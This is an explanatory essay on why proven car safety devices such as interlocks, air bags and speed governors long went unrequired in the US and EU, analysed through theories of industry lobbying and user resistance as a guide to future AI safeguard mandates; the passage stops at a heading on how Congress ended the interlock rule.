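# Why available safety technologies go unmandated, and what that predicts for AI safeguards

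## What a safety mandate is, and how long the delays have been

A safety mandate is a legal requirement that a product carry a protective device, or that a company take a precaution. For example, every new car sold in the United States must have seat belts. Buyers usually can't opt out of a mandated device. Governments also use softer tools, such as publishing ratings that reward well-equipped cars and persuading manufacturers to make joint promises. Sometimes they put the duty on the user instead, as nearly every US state does by fining people who don't wear seat belts.

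Mandates have often arrived long after the devices. Seat-belt reminders, the lights and sounds that tell occupants a belt is unfastened, are one example. By 2002 Ford was selling cars with a reminder that repeated for up to five minutes, and researchers in Oklahoma saw 76 percent of drivers wearing belts in those cars, compared with 71 percent in similar Fords without it. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study requested by Congress, a gain of that size across all US passenger vehicles would save at least 1,250 lives a year, at modest cost. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring long-lasting reminders, and manufacturers have until September 2028 to comply.

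The reasons for these delays now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too. Developers already have some safeguards (technical or organisational measures intended to stop an AI system from causing harm), and legislators are deciding which to require. Cars offer a long and unusually well-documented record of such decisions.

### How hard a device presses on its user

Safety devices differ in how much pressure they put on the person at the controls. Some only inform, such as a dashboard light that shows an open belt, which the driver can ignore. A reminder that chimes for minutes is harder to ignore. Other devices prevent unsafe operation. An interlock stops a machine from starting or running until someone meets a condition, such as fastening the belt or giving a sober breath sample, and a speed governor, also called a speed limiter, holds the vehicle below a set speed. An air bag, by contrast,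 operates unseen, and most drivers never learn whether theirs works.

The Transportation Research Board ranked belt devices along much the same scale and concluded that the more intrusive a device is, the less willing motorists are to accept it. Acceptance affects safety because a driver who hates a device can disconnect it, buy a different car or complain to a member of Congress, and a device that everyone disconnects saves nobody, however well it performed in trials. The committee also noted that people who always buckle up rarely or never encounter the device, so even a harsh interlock barely inconveniences them, provided that its sensors work.

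One technology can sit at several points on the scale. Intelligent speed assistance detects the local speed limit and either warns the driver (the passive version) or holds the car to the limit (the active version), and both versions can use the same sensors. Passive alcohol detection would measure a driver's alcohol level without the driver noticing, but its effect would be obvious to a drunk driver whose car it stopped from moving. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is close, goes unnoticed on nearly every trip but is very noticeable when it activates.

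The kind of device also determines how much harm a false alarm does. A false alarm occurs when a device warns or blocks someone who was doing nothing dangerous. A light that comes on wrongly is a small annoyance, but an interlock can leave a sober person stranded.

### How the United States makes a vehicle safety standard

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act) gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets these standards. Each must be practicable, be objective and meet a need for motor vehicle safety.

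Outsiders tend to underrate the requirement that a standard be "objective." US manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. A standard therefore needs a test procedure so specific that a manufacturer can know "with certainty at the time of certification" whether a vehicle will pass, in the words of NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). A manufacturer can test a belt anchorage by pulling on it with a stated force, but testing an alcohol sensor requires a machine that simulates a drunk person's breath, and NHTSA has had to develop a prototype of one.

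A device can be "practicable" before it is on sale. Congress intended in 1966 that standards could force manufacturers to develop better technology than they had. How far an agency can go in requiring this is one of the main points of dispute in the cases that follow.

Anyone can start the process. NHTSA may act on its own research, Congress may order a rule, or an outside party such as a safety group or a carmaker may file a petition. From there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the work goes in this order:

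1. NHTSA drafts a rule. It may first publish an advance notice, which asks the public questions before the agency commits itself to a text.
2. NHTSA publishes the proposed rule and opens it to public comment.
3. Staff read and weigh the comments, which can run to hundreds of thousands. The law obliges them to do so.
4. If NHTSA then changes the rule in a way the public could not reasonably have expected, it publishes a second notice and takes comments again.
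5. NHTSA issues the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

A final rule can still change. Manufacturers and others may petition NHTSA to reconsider it or challenge it in federal court, and the court can make the agency redo part of its work. The compliance date, after which new vehicles must meet the standard, matters most to car buyers and usually falls years after the rule takes effect.

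NHTSA's seat belt reminder rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025), went through most of this process. The safety groups Public Citizen and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had petitioned for rear-seat warnings, and in 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to begin a rulemaking on them. The final rule appeared on 3 January 2025 and took effect that March. Manufacturers had until September 2026 to comply for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats. According to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, they petitioned for more time, arguing that the short notice could delay or cancel some models, and in April 2026 NHTSA moved both deadlines to September 2028. It refused most of their other requests.

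Court rulings also affect safety rules. According to Covington, NHTSA rewrote the test procedure for seat belt anchorages in September 2024 after losing a case. An association of truck and engine makers then petitioned against the new procedure, and the agency has proposed giving the heaviest vehicles three more years to comply.

Agencies do not always complete the rules that Congress orders. NHTSA (2024) reported that it had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings Congress ordered in three transport laws: 17 of 21 from the 2012 law, 17 of 25 from the 2015 law, and 4 of 11 from the 2021 law.

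### Cost per life saved

If a device works, the debate over requiring it is usually about cost. A common measure is cost per life saved, which is the yearly cost of a requirement divided by the number of deaths it prevents in a year. For example, if a hypothetical device adds $20 to the price of each new car and Americans buy 15 million new cars a year, requiring it costs them $300 million a year. If the device prevents 50 deaths a year, the cost per life saved is $6 million.

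Whether $6 million is too much depends on how much the government values preventing a death. In its February 2026 report on alcohol detection, NHTSA used about $14.1 million, in 2024 dollars. Figures like this come mostly from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, so they don't put a price on any particular person. If a million people would each pay $14.10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. By that measure, the hypothetical device is well worth requiring, and would be even if it saved only 22 lives a year, or if it saved 50 and cost up to $47 a car.

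In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or over the common legal alcohol limit, and NHTSA estimates that alcohol helped to cause 94 percent of such crashes. Valued at the same figure per death, the deaths attributed to alcohol come to about $165 billion a year. A device that prevented a tenth of them could cost around $1,000 a car and still pass a cost-benefit test.

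Analysts compare the cost of equipping one year's new cars with all the deaths those cars will prevent before their owners scrap them. Counting only the deaths prevented in the first year would greatly overstate the cost per life saved, because a mandate reaches only new cars and there are very roughly 300 million vehicles on US roads. In that year the hypothetical device would be in one vehicle out of twenty, so it would prevent two or three deaths instead of 50, and the cost per life saved would come out at $100 million or more.

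The number of lives saved is the least certain figure in the calculation because it depends on how people will behave. NHTSA estimated that rear-seat belt reminders would prevent 148 injuries a year if belt use among passengers aged 11 and over rose by 3 percentage points, and 221 if it rose by 5. Cost can also limit how far a rule extends. The agency left the front centre seat out of the reminder rule partly because a warning there would not have been cost-effective. The calculation also tends to omit nonmonetary burdens, such as the time a sober driver loses to a faulty interlock.

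### The record of delay

The table gives the main dates for six devices in the United States. "Required" means the year a government issued the requirement, often well before manufacturers had to comply.

| Device | First available | First proposed as a requirement | Required | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed governor (cars) | By the 1920s | 1923, in a city ballot in Cincinnati | Never | No federal requirement for new cars |
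| Seat-belt interlock | Early 1970s | Early 1970s | In force from August 1973 | No requirement; Congress barred NHTSA from imposing one in 1974 |
| Seat-belt reminder | 1972 (brief); by 2002 (long-lasting) | By 2012 for rear seats | 1970s (brief, driver only); 2025 (long-lasting, and rear seats) | Compliance due September 2028 |
| Air bag | 1973 | 1969 | 1984 (air bag or automatic belt); 1991 (air bag) | In force for all new cars since the late 1990s |
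| Automatic emergency braking | 2003, in Japan | By 2021 | 2024 | Compliance due September 2029; NHTSA proposes September 2031 |
| Passive alcohol detection | Not yet on sale | 2021, by order of Congress | Not yet | No proposed rule |

The speed governor has had the longest delay, about a century. Air bags took nearly thirty years to get from first proposal to every new car, and rear-seat reminders will have taken at least sixteen. The delays in the table differ in kind, though, and the puzzle of why nobody required a cheap device fits some of them much better than others.

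The seat-belt interlock requirement came into force soon after the device existed and lasted about fourteen months before Congress forbade it. Four years before General Motors sold the first air bags to the public, the government had already proposed requiring them.

Whether automatic emergency braking counts as an available technology depends on how well it has to work, which is what the dispute over its mandate is about. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called it "standard on almost all light-duty vehicles" in the agency's press release *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026). This is largely the result of a pledge by twenty manufacturers to fit it to nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. They have now met the last goal of that pledge, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking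 commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The 2024 rule sets a harder standard than the pledge. It covers speeds of up to 90 mph, and in NHTSA's preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Morrison gave this as the reason for the extension. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

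In November 2021 Congress gave the government three years to require passive alcohol detection, with a possible extension of up to three more. The first deadline passed, and *Kill-Switch Update* (Fix, 2026) reported on 24 October 2026 that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule. The rule is late, but this is harder than the other cases to call an available device going unrequired. NHTSA had found no car in production that could passively detect a driver at or over the limit, so carmakers had nothing to fit.

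There are five main explanations for the delays, and more than one can be true of the same device. The first is that producers block mandates, because a few companies each stand to lose a great deal from a rule while millions of people each gain a little, so the companies fight harder. The second is that users resist devices that restrain them, though they tolerate ones that protect them unobtrusively. Third, rulemaking may stall even without strong opposition, because of research, comments, petitions, lawsuits and staff shortages. The fourth explanation is that many devices were not ready, or were too expensive for the number of lives they would have saved. Fifth, voluntary adoption, in which manufacturers fit a device without being legally required to, may take the place of a mandate before the agency finishes writing one.

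## The view that producers block mandates

Economists and political scientists worked out this explanation between 1965 and 1980. Most of them were studying politics in general rather than cars, and wanted to know why small groups so often get their way in democracies, where large groups have more votes.

### Why small groups act and large ones don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a group with a common interest won't necessarily act to advance it, even if every member is rational and would gain. The problem arises when the gain is what Olson called a collective good, a benefit that reaches everyone in the group whether or not they helped to obtain it. Safer roads are an example. Someone who never heard of a braking rule gets the same protection as someone who campaigned for it for years, so each person does best by leaving the campaigning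 to others. Economists call a person who does this a free rider.

Olson also worked out when a member will act anyway. Suppose a group would gain V in total from an outcome that costs C to achieve, and one member would receive a fraction F of that gain. That member comes out ahead by acting alone only if F × V is greater than C. Olson gives the example of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. The owner of vast estates might save enough to justify paying for the whole campaign, but the owner of a cottage never would.

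Even a member who pays will stop when spending another dollar would bring that member less than a dollar back, however much it would benefit the others. Small groups therefore spend less on their common cause than would be best for the group, and the largest member pays most of the cost. But they do spend something, and most industries are small groups. Olson noted that 153 of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than twenty members. Large groups usually organise only if someone compels people to join, or if an organisation attracts members by providing something else, such as a professional journal, and lobbies as a by-product.

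A hypothetical safety rule shows how lopsided the incentives can be. The rule would cost ten carmakers $100 million each and give 200 million drivers $10 each in added safety. The total benefit is $2 billion and the total cost is $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. Suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 25 percentage points. That is worth $25 million to each carmaker, so any one of them would have reason to pay for the whole campaign. If they split the bill, each pays $2 million.

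The drivers could match that campaign for ten cents each. But one driver's ten cents won't change whether the rule passes, and if it does pass, every driver gets the $10 whether or not they contributed. Even writing to a member of Congress is a poor use of time. If the letter raised the chance of the rule by one in a million, which is generous, it would be worth a thousandth of a cent to the writer.

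The example leaves out that if every carmaker must fit the same device, all of them can raise their prices, and buyers end up paying much of the $1 billion. Firms then lose less than in the example and have less reason to fight. They lose most when a device makes the car itself less attractive, so one would expect them to resist a speed governor harder than a part nobody notices that adds $20 to the price.

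Olson argued that an industry tends to prevail on issues that particularly affect it, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, because nobody else has organised. But on questions that divide the whole country, businesses are a large group and have the same trouble organising as other large groups. Olson's example was their failure to stop progressive taxation.

### What industries get from government

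Six years later the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, applied similar reasoning to politicians. If a representative denies favours to ten large industries, all ten will work hard to elect somebody else. The voters who benefit from the refusal hardly notice, because learning about an oil quota takes more time than it is worth to them. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

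This claim concerns rules that industries want, but the same reasoning applies to rules they don't want, and Stigler's figures on occupational licensing offer some evidence for that. Licensing tends to raise the price of an occupation's services. Businesses that employ many of its members have reason to organise against it, whereas scattered customers don't. Stigler compared ten licensed professions, such as dentists and lawyers, with seven unlicensed ones, such as draftsmen. On average, about 40 percent of people in the licensed professions worked for an employer, against 89 percent in the unlicensed ones. The comparison is rough, and Stigler claimed only modest support from it. His general thesis has been criticised more strongly. The first criticism in an anniversary essay on the article in ProMarket, an online magazine published by a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, was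 that he overclaimed.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson also found the thesis too simple, and edited a book of case studies, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), partly to test it. Its best-known idea, which DeLong (1982) described in a review, *Models of Regulation*, is that the kind of politics a rule produces depends on who bears its costs and who receives its benefits. The labels in the table are Wilson's, but the examples are not.

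| | Benefits spread over many people | Benefits concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread over many people** | Majoritarian politics (a national speed limit) | Client politics (a quota on oil imports) |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics (most safety mandates) | Interest-group politics (a limit on truck weights that railroads want and truckers oppose) |

Legislatures pass safety mandates even though most have concentrated costs and diffuse benefits, which Olson's reasoning suggests should make them rare. As the political scientist Melnick observed, it is easy to conclude from Olson that lawmakers will neglect people who want clean air, but Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970. Wilson's word "entrepreneurial" suggests that such rules pass when someone makes a scattered public care about the issue for long enough to force a vote.

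Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published a book on dangerous car design in 1965, and General Motors hired private detectives to look for damaging information about him. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a blog essay on The Third Bit about how industries resist regulation, recounts how the company's president had to apologise before a Senate committee on national television. Congress passed the Safety Act in 1966. A company can lose badly when the public is watching, but the Act left the choice of safety devices to an agency whose daily work few people follow.

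DeLong also relayed an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This is often true of safety rules. Carmakers usually have to guess whether they or buyers will end up paying for a device, so they may fight a rule that turns out to cost them little.

### The Cincinnati vote on speed governors

City people in the early 1920s tended to see the car as an intruder. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an article adapted from the historian Peter Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*, describes judges and newspapers that sided with pedestrians almost automatically. In 1923, a New York traffic court judge said that nobody had an inherent right to drive a car.

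In Cincinnati, a city of about 400,000 people, cars were killing around a hundred people a year. In June 1922 a small committee announced that it would collect signatures for an ordinance requiring every car driven in the city to carry a governor limiting it to 25 mph. An attorney, Eli Frankenstein, chaired the committee, and its members included a railroad employee, a railroad auditor, the president of a rubber company and a letter carrier. All of its money, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, who ran a company that made barrel bungs. In 1915 he had hit and slightly injured a four-year-old boy while driving in the city. Cincinnati Magazine gives the fullest account of the campaign.

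About 42,000 people signed, roughly a tenth of the population. According to Norton's summary in The Page 99 Test's *Peter D. Norton's "Fighting Traffic"* (2008), the device would have shut off the engine when the car reached 25 mph. The city's 1917 speed limits were 8 mph downtown and 15 mph in residential districts, so a driver with a governor could still have broken both. Because the governor's limit was fixed, it would also have held a Cincinnati car to 25 mph on an empty country road. Visitors would have needed a governor to enter the city.

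The Cincinnati Automobile Club led the opposition. According to *The Creation of America's Car Culture*, an episode of the podcast The War on Cars for which Norton was interviewed, the club's leader, A.E. Middendorf, wrote to every car owner in the city and called the proposal "the most vicious ordinance" any community had ever faced. Opponents bought full-page newspaper advertisements, while the committee could afford only quarter pages. The opponents said the ordinance would build a wall around Cincinnati like the Great Wall of China. They also made the good technical point that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. On 6 November 1923, Middendorf put 400 people at the polls to argue with voters.

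The ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, according to Cincinnati Magazine. The War on Cars gives slightly lower figures, but support was about 13 percent in both counts. About a third as many people voted for the ordinance as had signed the petition.

It is unclear whether producers blocked this mandate or the public simply didn't want it. The campaign money doesn't look much like Olson's picture. Some 2,200 donors gave $7,365.50 to the main opposition committee, and although large corporations were among them, the average gift was $3.35. One rich man funded the campaign for the ordinance. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed it. Car owners were a large group by Olson's standards, but they were already organised. *The Modern Moloch*, from the radio programme 99% Invisible, explained that motor clubs made their living by selling memberships.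 A club that sells services to motorists can also lobby for them as a by-product.

The result is also awkward for Stigler, who thought that a direct and informed vote would defeat the sort of policy that industries obtain from legislators. Cincinnati had a direct vote, and the industry's side won it by more than six to one. A defender of the theory can answer that the vote wasn't informed, since one side spent five times as much as the other. The spending gap probably explains some of the drop from 42,000 signatures to 14,000 votes, though some of it also arose because signing a petition commits nobody to anything. But $7,000 of advertising seems unlikely to explain a margin of 78,000 votes.

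The objection that Cincinnati's motorists opposed the governor themselves is therefore correct, but many people without cars opposed it too. The country had roughly one car for every eight or nine people in 1923. At that rate Cincinnati would have had fewer than 50,000, so many of the 92,000 who voted no can't have owned one. Some lived with a car owner or hoped to buy a car, and others believed what realtors and insurers told them about property values and premiums. Producers at most helped to change the minds of people who had leaned towards governors, and didn't overrule a public that wanted them.

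What happened next fits the producer explanation better. Norton writes that dealers, clubs and manufacturers first worked together to redefine the street during this campaign. The industry stood to lose a great deal, because speed was the car's chief advantage over the streetcar. Slumping sales in 1923 and 1924 gave it another motive, as the historian's blog Automobile and American Life (2009) pointed out in a review of Norton's book.

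After the vote, the industry worked to shape traffic law. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called a national conference on street safety in 1924. Car interests dominated it, according to Longreads' *The Year That Cars Took the Roads Away from Pedestrians* (2014), and it produced a model traffic ordinance for cities to copy. In Los Angeles, a Studebaker salesman named Paul Hoffman recruited a Harvard graduate student, Miller McClintock, to write a traffic code that confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks. The city adopted it over the mayor's veto. Drivers killed more people in the seven months after adoption than in the same months a year earlier.

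Dealers and auto clubs also spread the word "jaywalker", from a slang term for a country bumpkin. Car firms paid boy scouts to hand out cards explaining the offence, Literary Hub reported, and at a New York safety demonstration in 1924 a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. By about 1930 most Americans expected pedestrians to keep out of the way of cars. A ballot on speed governors was by then hard to imagine, and carmakers didn't need to campaign against one.

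### Air bags, 1969 to 1991

An air bag costs the driver money but imposes no other burden, so it is a better test of whether producers can block a device that users would tolerate. The government first proposed requiring air bags in July 1969. It soon settled on a broader requirement for "passive restraints", meaning any device that protected people in the front seats without their having to do anything. Air bags would qualify, and so would automatic belts, which close around the passenger when the door shuts.

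On 27 April 1971 Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president, went to the White House to complain about safety rules. President Nixon taped the conversation. Iacocca called shoulder belts and head restraints a waste of money. Nixon told them that his views on such matters were "extremely pro-business" and had an aide, John Ehrlichman, follow up. Ford wanted the government to accept the seat-belt interlock in place of air bags. NHTSA then postponed passive restraints by about two years, to August 1975, and let manufacturers fit interlocks in the meantime.

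Evidence this direct is rare. Researchers can usually show that a company lobbied and that a rule was late, but they have to guess at the connection. Here a manufacturer asked the president for a change and the agency made it. NHTSA also had legal problems with the rule. In December 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could require better technology than carmakers then had. But the court found that NHTSA's description of the crash-test dummy wasn't objective enough, and ordered the agency to fix it before enforcing the requirement.

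After that the requirement changed with almost every transportation secretary. President Ford's secretary, William Coleman, suspended it in 1976. He thought passive restraints were feasible and affordable but feared that the public would rebel, as it had against the interlock two years earlier, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. President Carter's secretary, Brock Adams, dropped the trial in 1977 and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by model year 1984. The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in October 1981, its first year in office, when US carmakers were losing billions of dollars.

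In 1977 NHTSA expected manufacturers to put air bags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly of a type that an owner could unhook and leave unhooked. NHTSA cancelled the rule, saying it could no longer be sure that the rule would save many lives and that the rule might not be worth its cost of about $1 billion. The manufacturers' choice of the weakest way to comply thus became NHTSA's argument for dropping the requirement.

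Insurers led by State Farm sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The Court held that an agency needs reasons as good for cancelling a rule as for making one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider the obvious alternative of requiring air bags and no longer accepting belts. Justice White wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade, and had lost. The decision became one of the most cited in American administrative law because it applies to any agency that drops a rule without explaining why.

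The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering air bags. In July 1984 the new secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a compromise. Manufacturers would phase in passive restraints between the 1987 and 1990 models, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. To escape the requirement, carmakers promptly spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying state legislatures to fine people for not wearing belts. Many states passed such laws, but too few met Dole's conditions, so the requirement stood. The industry's lobbying thus helped pass laws that probably saved more lives than air bags have.

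By then the carmakers' position had shifted. In 1988 Iacocca, who now ran Chrysler, announced that the company would make driver air bags standard. Several manufacturers were already installing front air bags when Congress required them in all cars and light trucks in December 1991.

Estimates of how many people died because of the delay depend mostly on how well air bags are assumed to work. In 1977 the government estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but NHTSA credited front air bags with saving only about 2,800 lives in 2017, when nearly every car had them. Each year of delay leads to about as many deaths as a fully equipped fleet would prevent in a year, because one year's new cars never get the device. The requirement slipped by fourteen years, from August 1975 to the 1990 models, which implies about 39,000 deaths at 2,800 a year, or 168,000 at 12,000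 a year.

Even the lower figure probably overstates the effect of what producers did. Had the rule taken effect in 1975, many carmakers would have complied with automatic belts, and owners would have unhooked them. Early air bags also had faults, including inflating with enough force to kill a child in a slow crash. But thousands of people plainly died because of the delay, and in 1971 and 1981, the steps with the clearest record, the government acted to relieve the manufacturers.

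### Speed assistance in the European Union

The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring cars to respond to speed limits. Its General Safety Regulation of November 2019 required intelligent speed assistance in new car models from July 2022 and in every new car from July 2024. The car gets the limit from digital maps, cameras that read signs, or both. This answers the objection to Cincinnati's speed governor that a fixed device can't adjust to where the car is.

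The European Commission's original proposal, published in May 2018, was already mild. The driver would feel through the accelerator pedal that the car had reached the speed limit, and could push past it or switch the system off. The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association said the technology wasn't ready because maps lacked the limits for some roads and were out of date for others, cameras couldn't read obstructed signs, and drivers would get too many false warnings. It favoured starting with a display that showed the limit.

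Carmakers didn't get that, but the requirement became weaker at two points. The 2019 law allowed any other "dedicated, appropriate and effective feedback" as an alternative to the pedal. The 2021 technical rules then let manufacturers choose any one of four options. The strongest slows the car gently, and the weakest shows a visual signal and then, if the driver keeps speeding, makes a sound for a few seconds. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group that had pressed for the device for years, objected that drivers find beeps annoying and are likely to turn them off. The system must turn back on each time the car starts, but drivers can override or switch off every version.

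The case supports a modest version of the producer view. Carmakers couldn't stop the rule, but they got a cheaper and less intrusive one than the Commission had proposed. They may also have been right about the false warnings. There is no evidence that drivers would have liked a pedal that pushed back at the wrong speed any more than a chime.

Evidence on the effect of the rule is still thin. Europeans buy about 10.6 million new cars a year and own about 250 million, so by late 2026 roughly one car in ten will have come under the full requirement. If the warnings prevented a tenth of the deaths those cars would otherwise cause, the EU's 20,000 or so annual road deaths would fall by about 1 percent, and the total often changes by 2 or 3 percent from one year to the next. The Commission expected all the devices in the 2019 law, including speed assistance, to save over 25,000 lives by 2038.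 It isn't yet possible to tell from national death counts whether the law is on course to do that, and the effect of the speed warnings depends more on how many drivers switch them off than on anything carmakers did in 2019.

Still, the EU has a requirement and the United States doesn't. The nearest American equivalent was a California bill to require speed warnings in new cars, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

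### When producers want the rule

Producers also often want regulation, particularly when it hurts somebody else. Stigler's main example was the limits on truck weights that every US state had by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler found that states set stricter limits where rail hauls were short, since trucks threatened railroads most there, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks. The pattern was fairly strong for four-wheel trucks and weak for six-wheel ones.

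Railroads could present such limits as a way to protect the roads. A useful safety rule can also favour some companies over others without anyone intending it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that proving a drug safe and effective costs so much that large companies manage it far more easily than small innovators. In 2006, large trucking companies that already limited their own trucks' speed were among those who asked the US government to require speed limiters on every heavy truck.

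Other producers want a mandate because they own the technology it would require. Stephen Gass, an inventor and patent lawyer, developed a table saw that stops its blade within milliseconds of touching skin. The established toolmakers declined to license it, so Gass founded a company, SawStop, and in 2003 petitioned the US consumer safety agency to require the technology. Rivals replied that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. In 2024, after the agency had been considering the matter for 21 years, SawStop promised to give up a key patent if the agency adopted the rule.

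These cases show that "producers block mandates" is too broad. Producers' interests in a safety rule differ, and the rule's chances depend partly on whether some of them gain from it. The legal scholar Wansley (2015) concluded that when powerful interests oppose a rule that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire" by recruiting other powerful interests to support it. Air bags show that this can work. A few large insurers, which paid for injuries and could afford good lawyers, took the government to the Supreme Court and won, while millions of drivers with the same interest had no reason to try.

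SawStop shows that a producer's support for a mandate can also fail, because a company that profits from a rule is easy to attack. The same companies don't always take the same side. In January 2025, carmakers that had voluntarily promised to fit automatic braking went to court against a rule requiring a more demanding version.

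## The view that users refuse devices that restrain them

The government required seat-belt interlocks, carmakers fitted them to their 1974 models, and within about fourteen months the people who bought those cars had got Congress to abolish the requirement. Carmakers therefore don't explain the interlock's failure very well. Many officials concluded that users ultimately decide whether a safety device lasts. Thirty years later, the Transportation Research Board found that NHTSA and the manufacturers were still wary of any technology the public might find too intrusive.

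On this view, people will pay for safety but won't put up with being controlled. An air bag costs more than an interlock but does nothing until a crash, whereas drivers had to comply with the interlock several times a day. Politicians hear from drivers the interlock annoys but seldom from those who survived a crash because of it, who may not know that it saved them. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over any policy that forced people to wear belts, whether by a device or by a fine.

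### The interlock on 1974 cars

A milder device came before the interlock. From January 1972, NHTSA let carmakers install either passive restraints or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by knotting the belt or buckling it behind them. According to *Safety Sells*, an IIHS history of the air bag dispute, observers saw 18 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1972 cars with the buzzer and 16 percent in 1972 cars without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

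The interlock was harder to defeat because it checked the order of events. One sensor detected weight on the seat, and another detected whether someone had pulled the belt out more than four inches. The engine would start only if the weight came first and the belt second, so owners could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt knotted or buckled. The requirement covered the driver's seat and the outer front passenger seat, and took effect on 15 August 1973.

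The seat sensor couldn't tell a person from a bag of groceries or a dog. A man who worked for Ford at the time recalled in The Detroit Bureau, a car news site, that he had to lean out of the door of his 1974 Ford station wagon to reverse down a long, curving driveway, but the shoulder belt stopped him. So he buckled up, started the engine, unbuckled, reversed, and buckled up again. A reader of the site remembered a Mercury that no longer started, however often its owner clicked the belt, until the dealer fitted a separate starter button.

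Even a low fault rate would have caused a lot of trouble. Suppose eight million interlock cars were on the road, their owners started each one four times a day, and a fault prevented one start in 10,000. That would strand 3,200 drivers a day, and some of them would complain to newspapers.

The former Ford man blamed haste, and remembered manufacturers getting six months' notice. NHTSA actually proposed the interlock in October 1971 and adopted it in February 1972, eighteen months before it took effect. But in February 1973 a court struck out the crash-injury limits attached to it, and NHTSA didn't publish the corrected rule until June, so carmakers had only two to six months to build to the final version.

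NHTSA also did very little testing. It cited no research on the interlock in 1971, because none existed. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had funded before the requirement began, a rental-car trial published in April 1973. Renters wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no device, on about 50 percent in cars with either of two kinds of buzzer, and on 56 percent in cars with the interlock. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. The trial thus gave little reason to expect an interlock to do much better than a buzzer, and clear warning that many owners would disconnect it.

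Other trials were more encouraging. *Evaluation safety belt interlock system* describes one whose results suggested that most drivers would accept or even welcome a device that clearly reminded them to buckle up. But people in a trial know they will soon hand the car back, so they may not be as accepting of the device in a car they own.

### Belt use doubled, then fell back

Once the cars were on sale, roadside observers counted how many drivers wore belts in interlock cars and in slightly older cars that had only the buzzer.

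| Survey | Interlock | Buzzer only |
|---|---|---|
| City drivers (IIHS, early 1974) | 53% | 27% |
| Six metropolitan areas (published 1975) | 59% | 28% |
| Nineteen cities (NHTSA, published 1976) | 67% | 28% |

These totals understate the gain, because many drivers in the older cars wore only a lap belt. In the six metropolitan areas, the share wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose from 7 percent to 48 percent. General Motors engineers who reviewed 706 fatal crashes estimated that lap belts alone would have saved 17 percent of those killed, and lap and shoulder belts together 31 percent, though the insurer Allstate disputed their choice of crashes. A later study of cars damaged badly enough to need towing also found fewer severe injuries with the 1974 belts than with lap belts alone.

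Many owners disabled the interlock, often with help from mechanics. In a 1974 newspaper column, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly cited an IIHS finding that 41 percent of drivers of 1974 models had found a way around it. The observers in the six metropolitan areas saw the same share of drivers without a belt, so her figure may include people who buckled up to start the engine and then unbuckled.

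A later NHTSA survey, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, found that only 29 percent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24 percent in 1975 models and 21 percent in 1976 models. People in newer cars normally wear belts more than people in older ones, so belt use in the 1974 cars was still unusually high, but most of the gain had disappeared.

By the time of that survey, Congress had made it legal for garages to disconnect the interlock, so the survey isn't a clean test of how long the device would otherwise have stayed connected. It does cast doubt on the former Ford employee's estimate that the interlock would have saved 175,000 lives over 35 years. That estimate assumes 5,000 lives saved a year, which would require most owners to have left the device alone.

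### How Congress ended it

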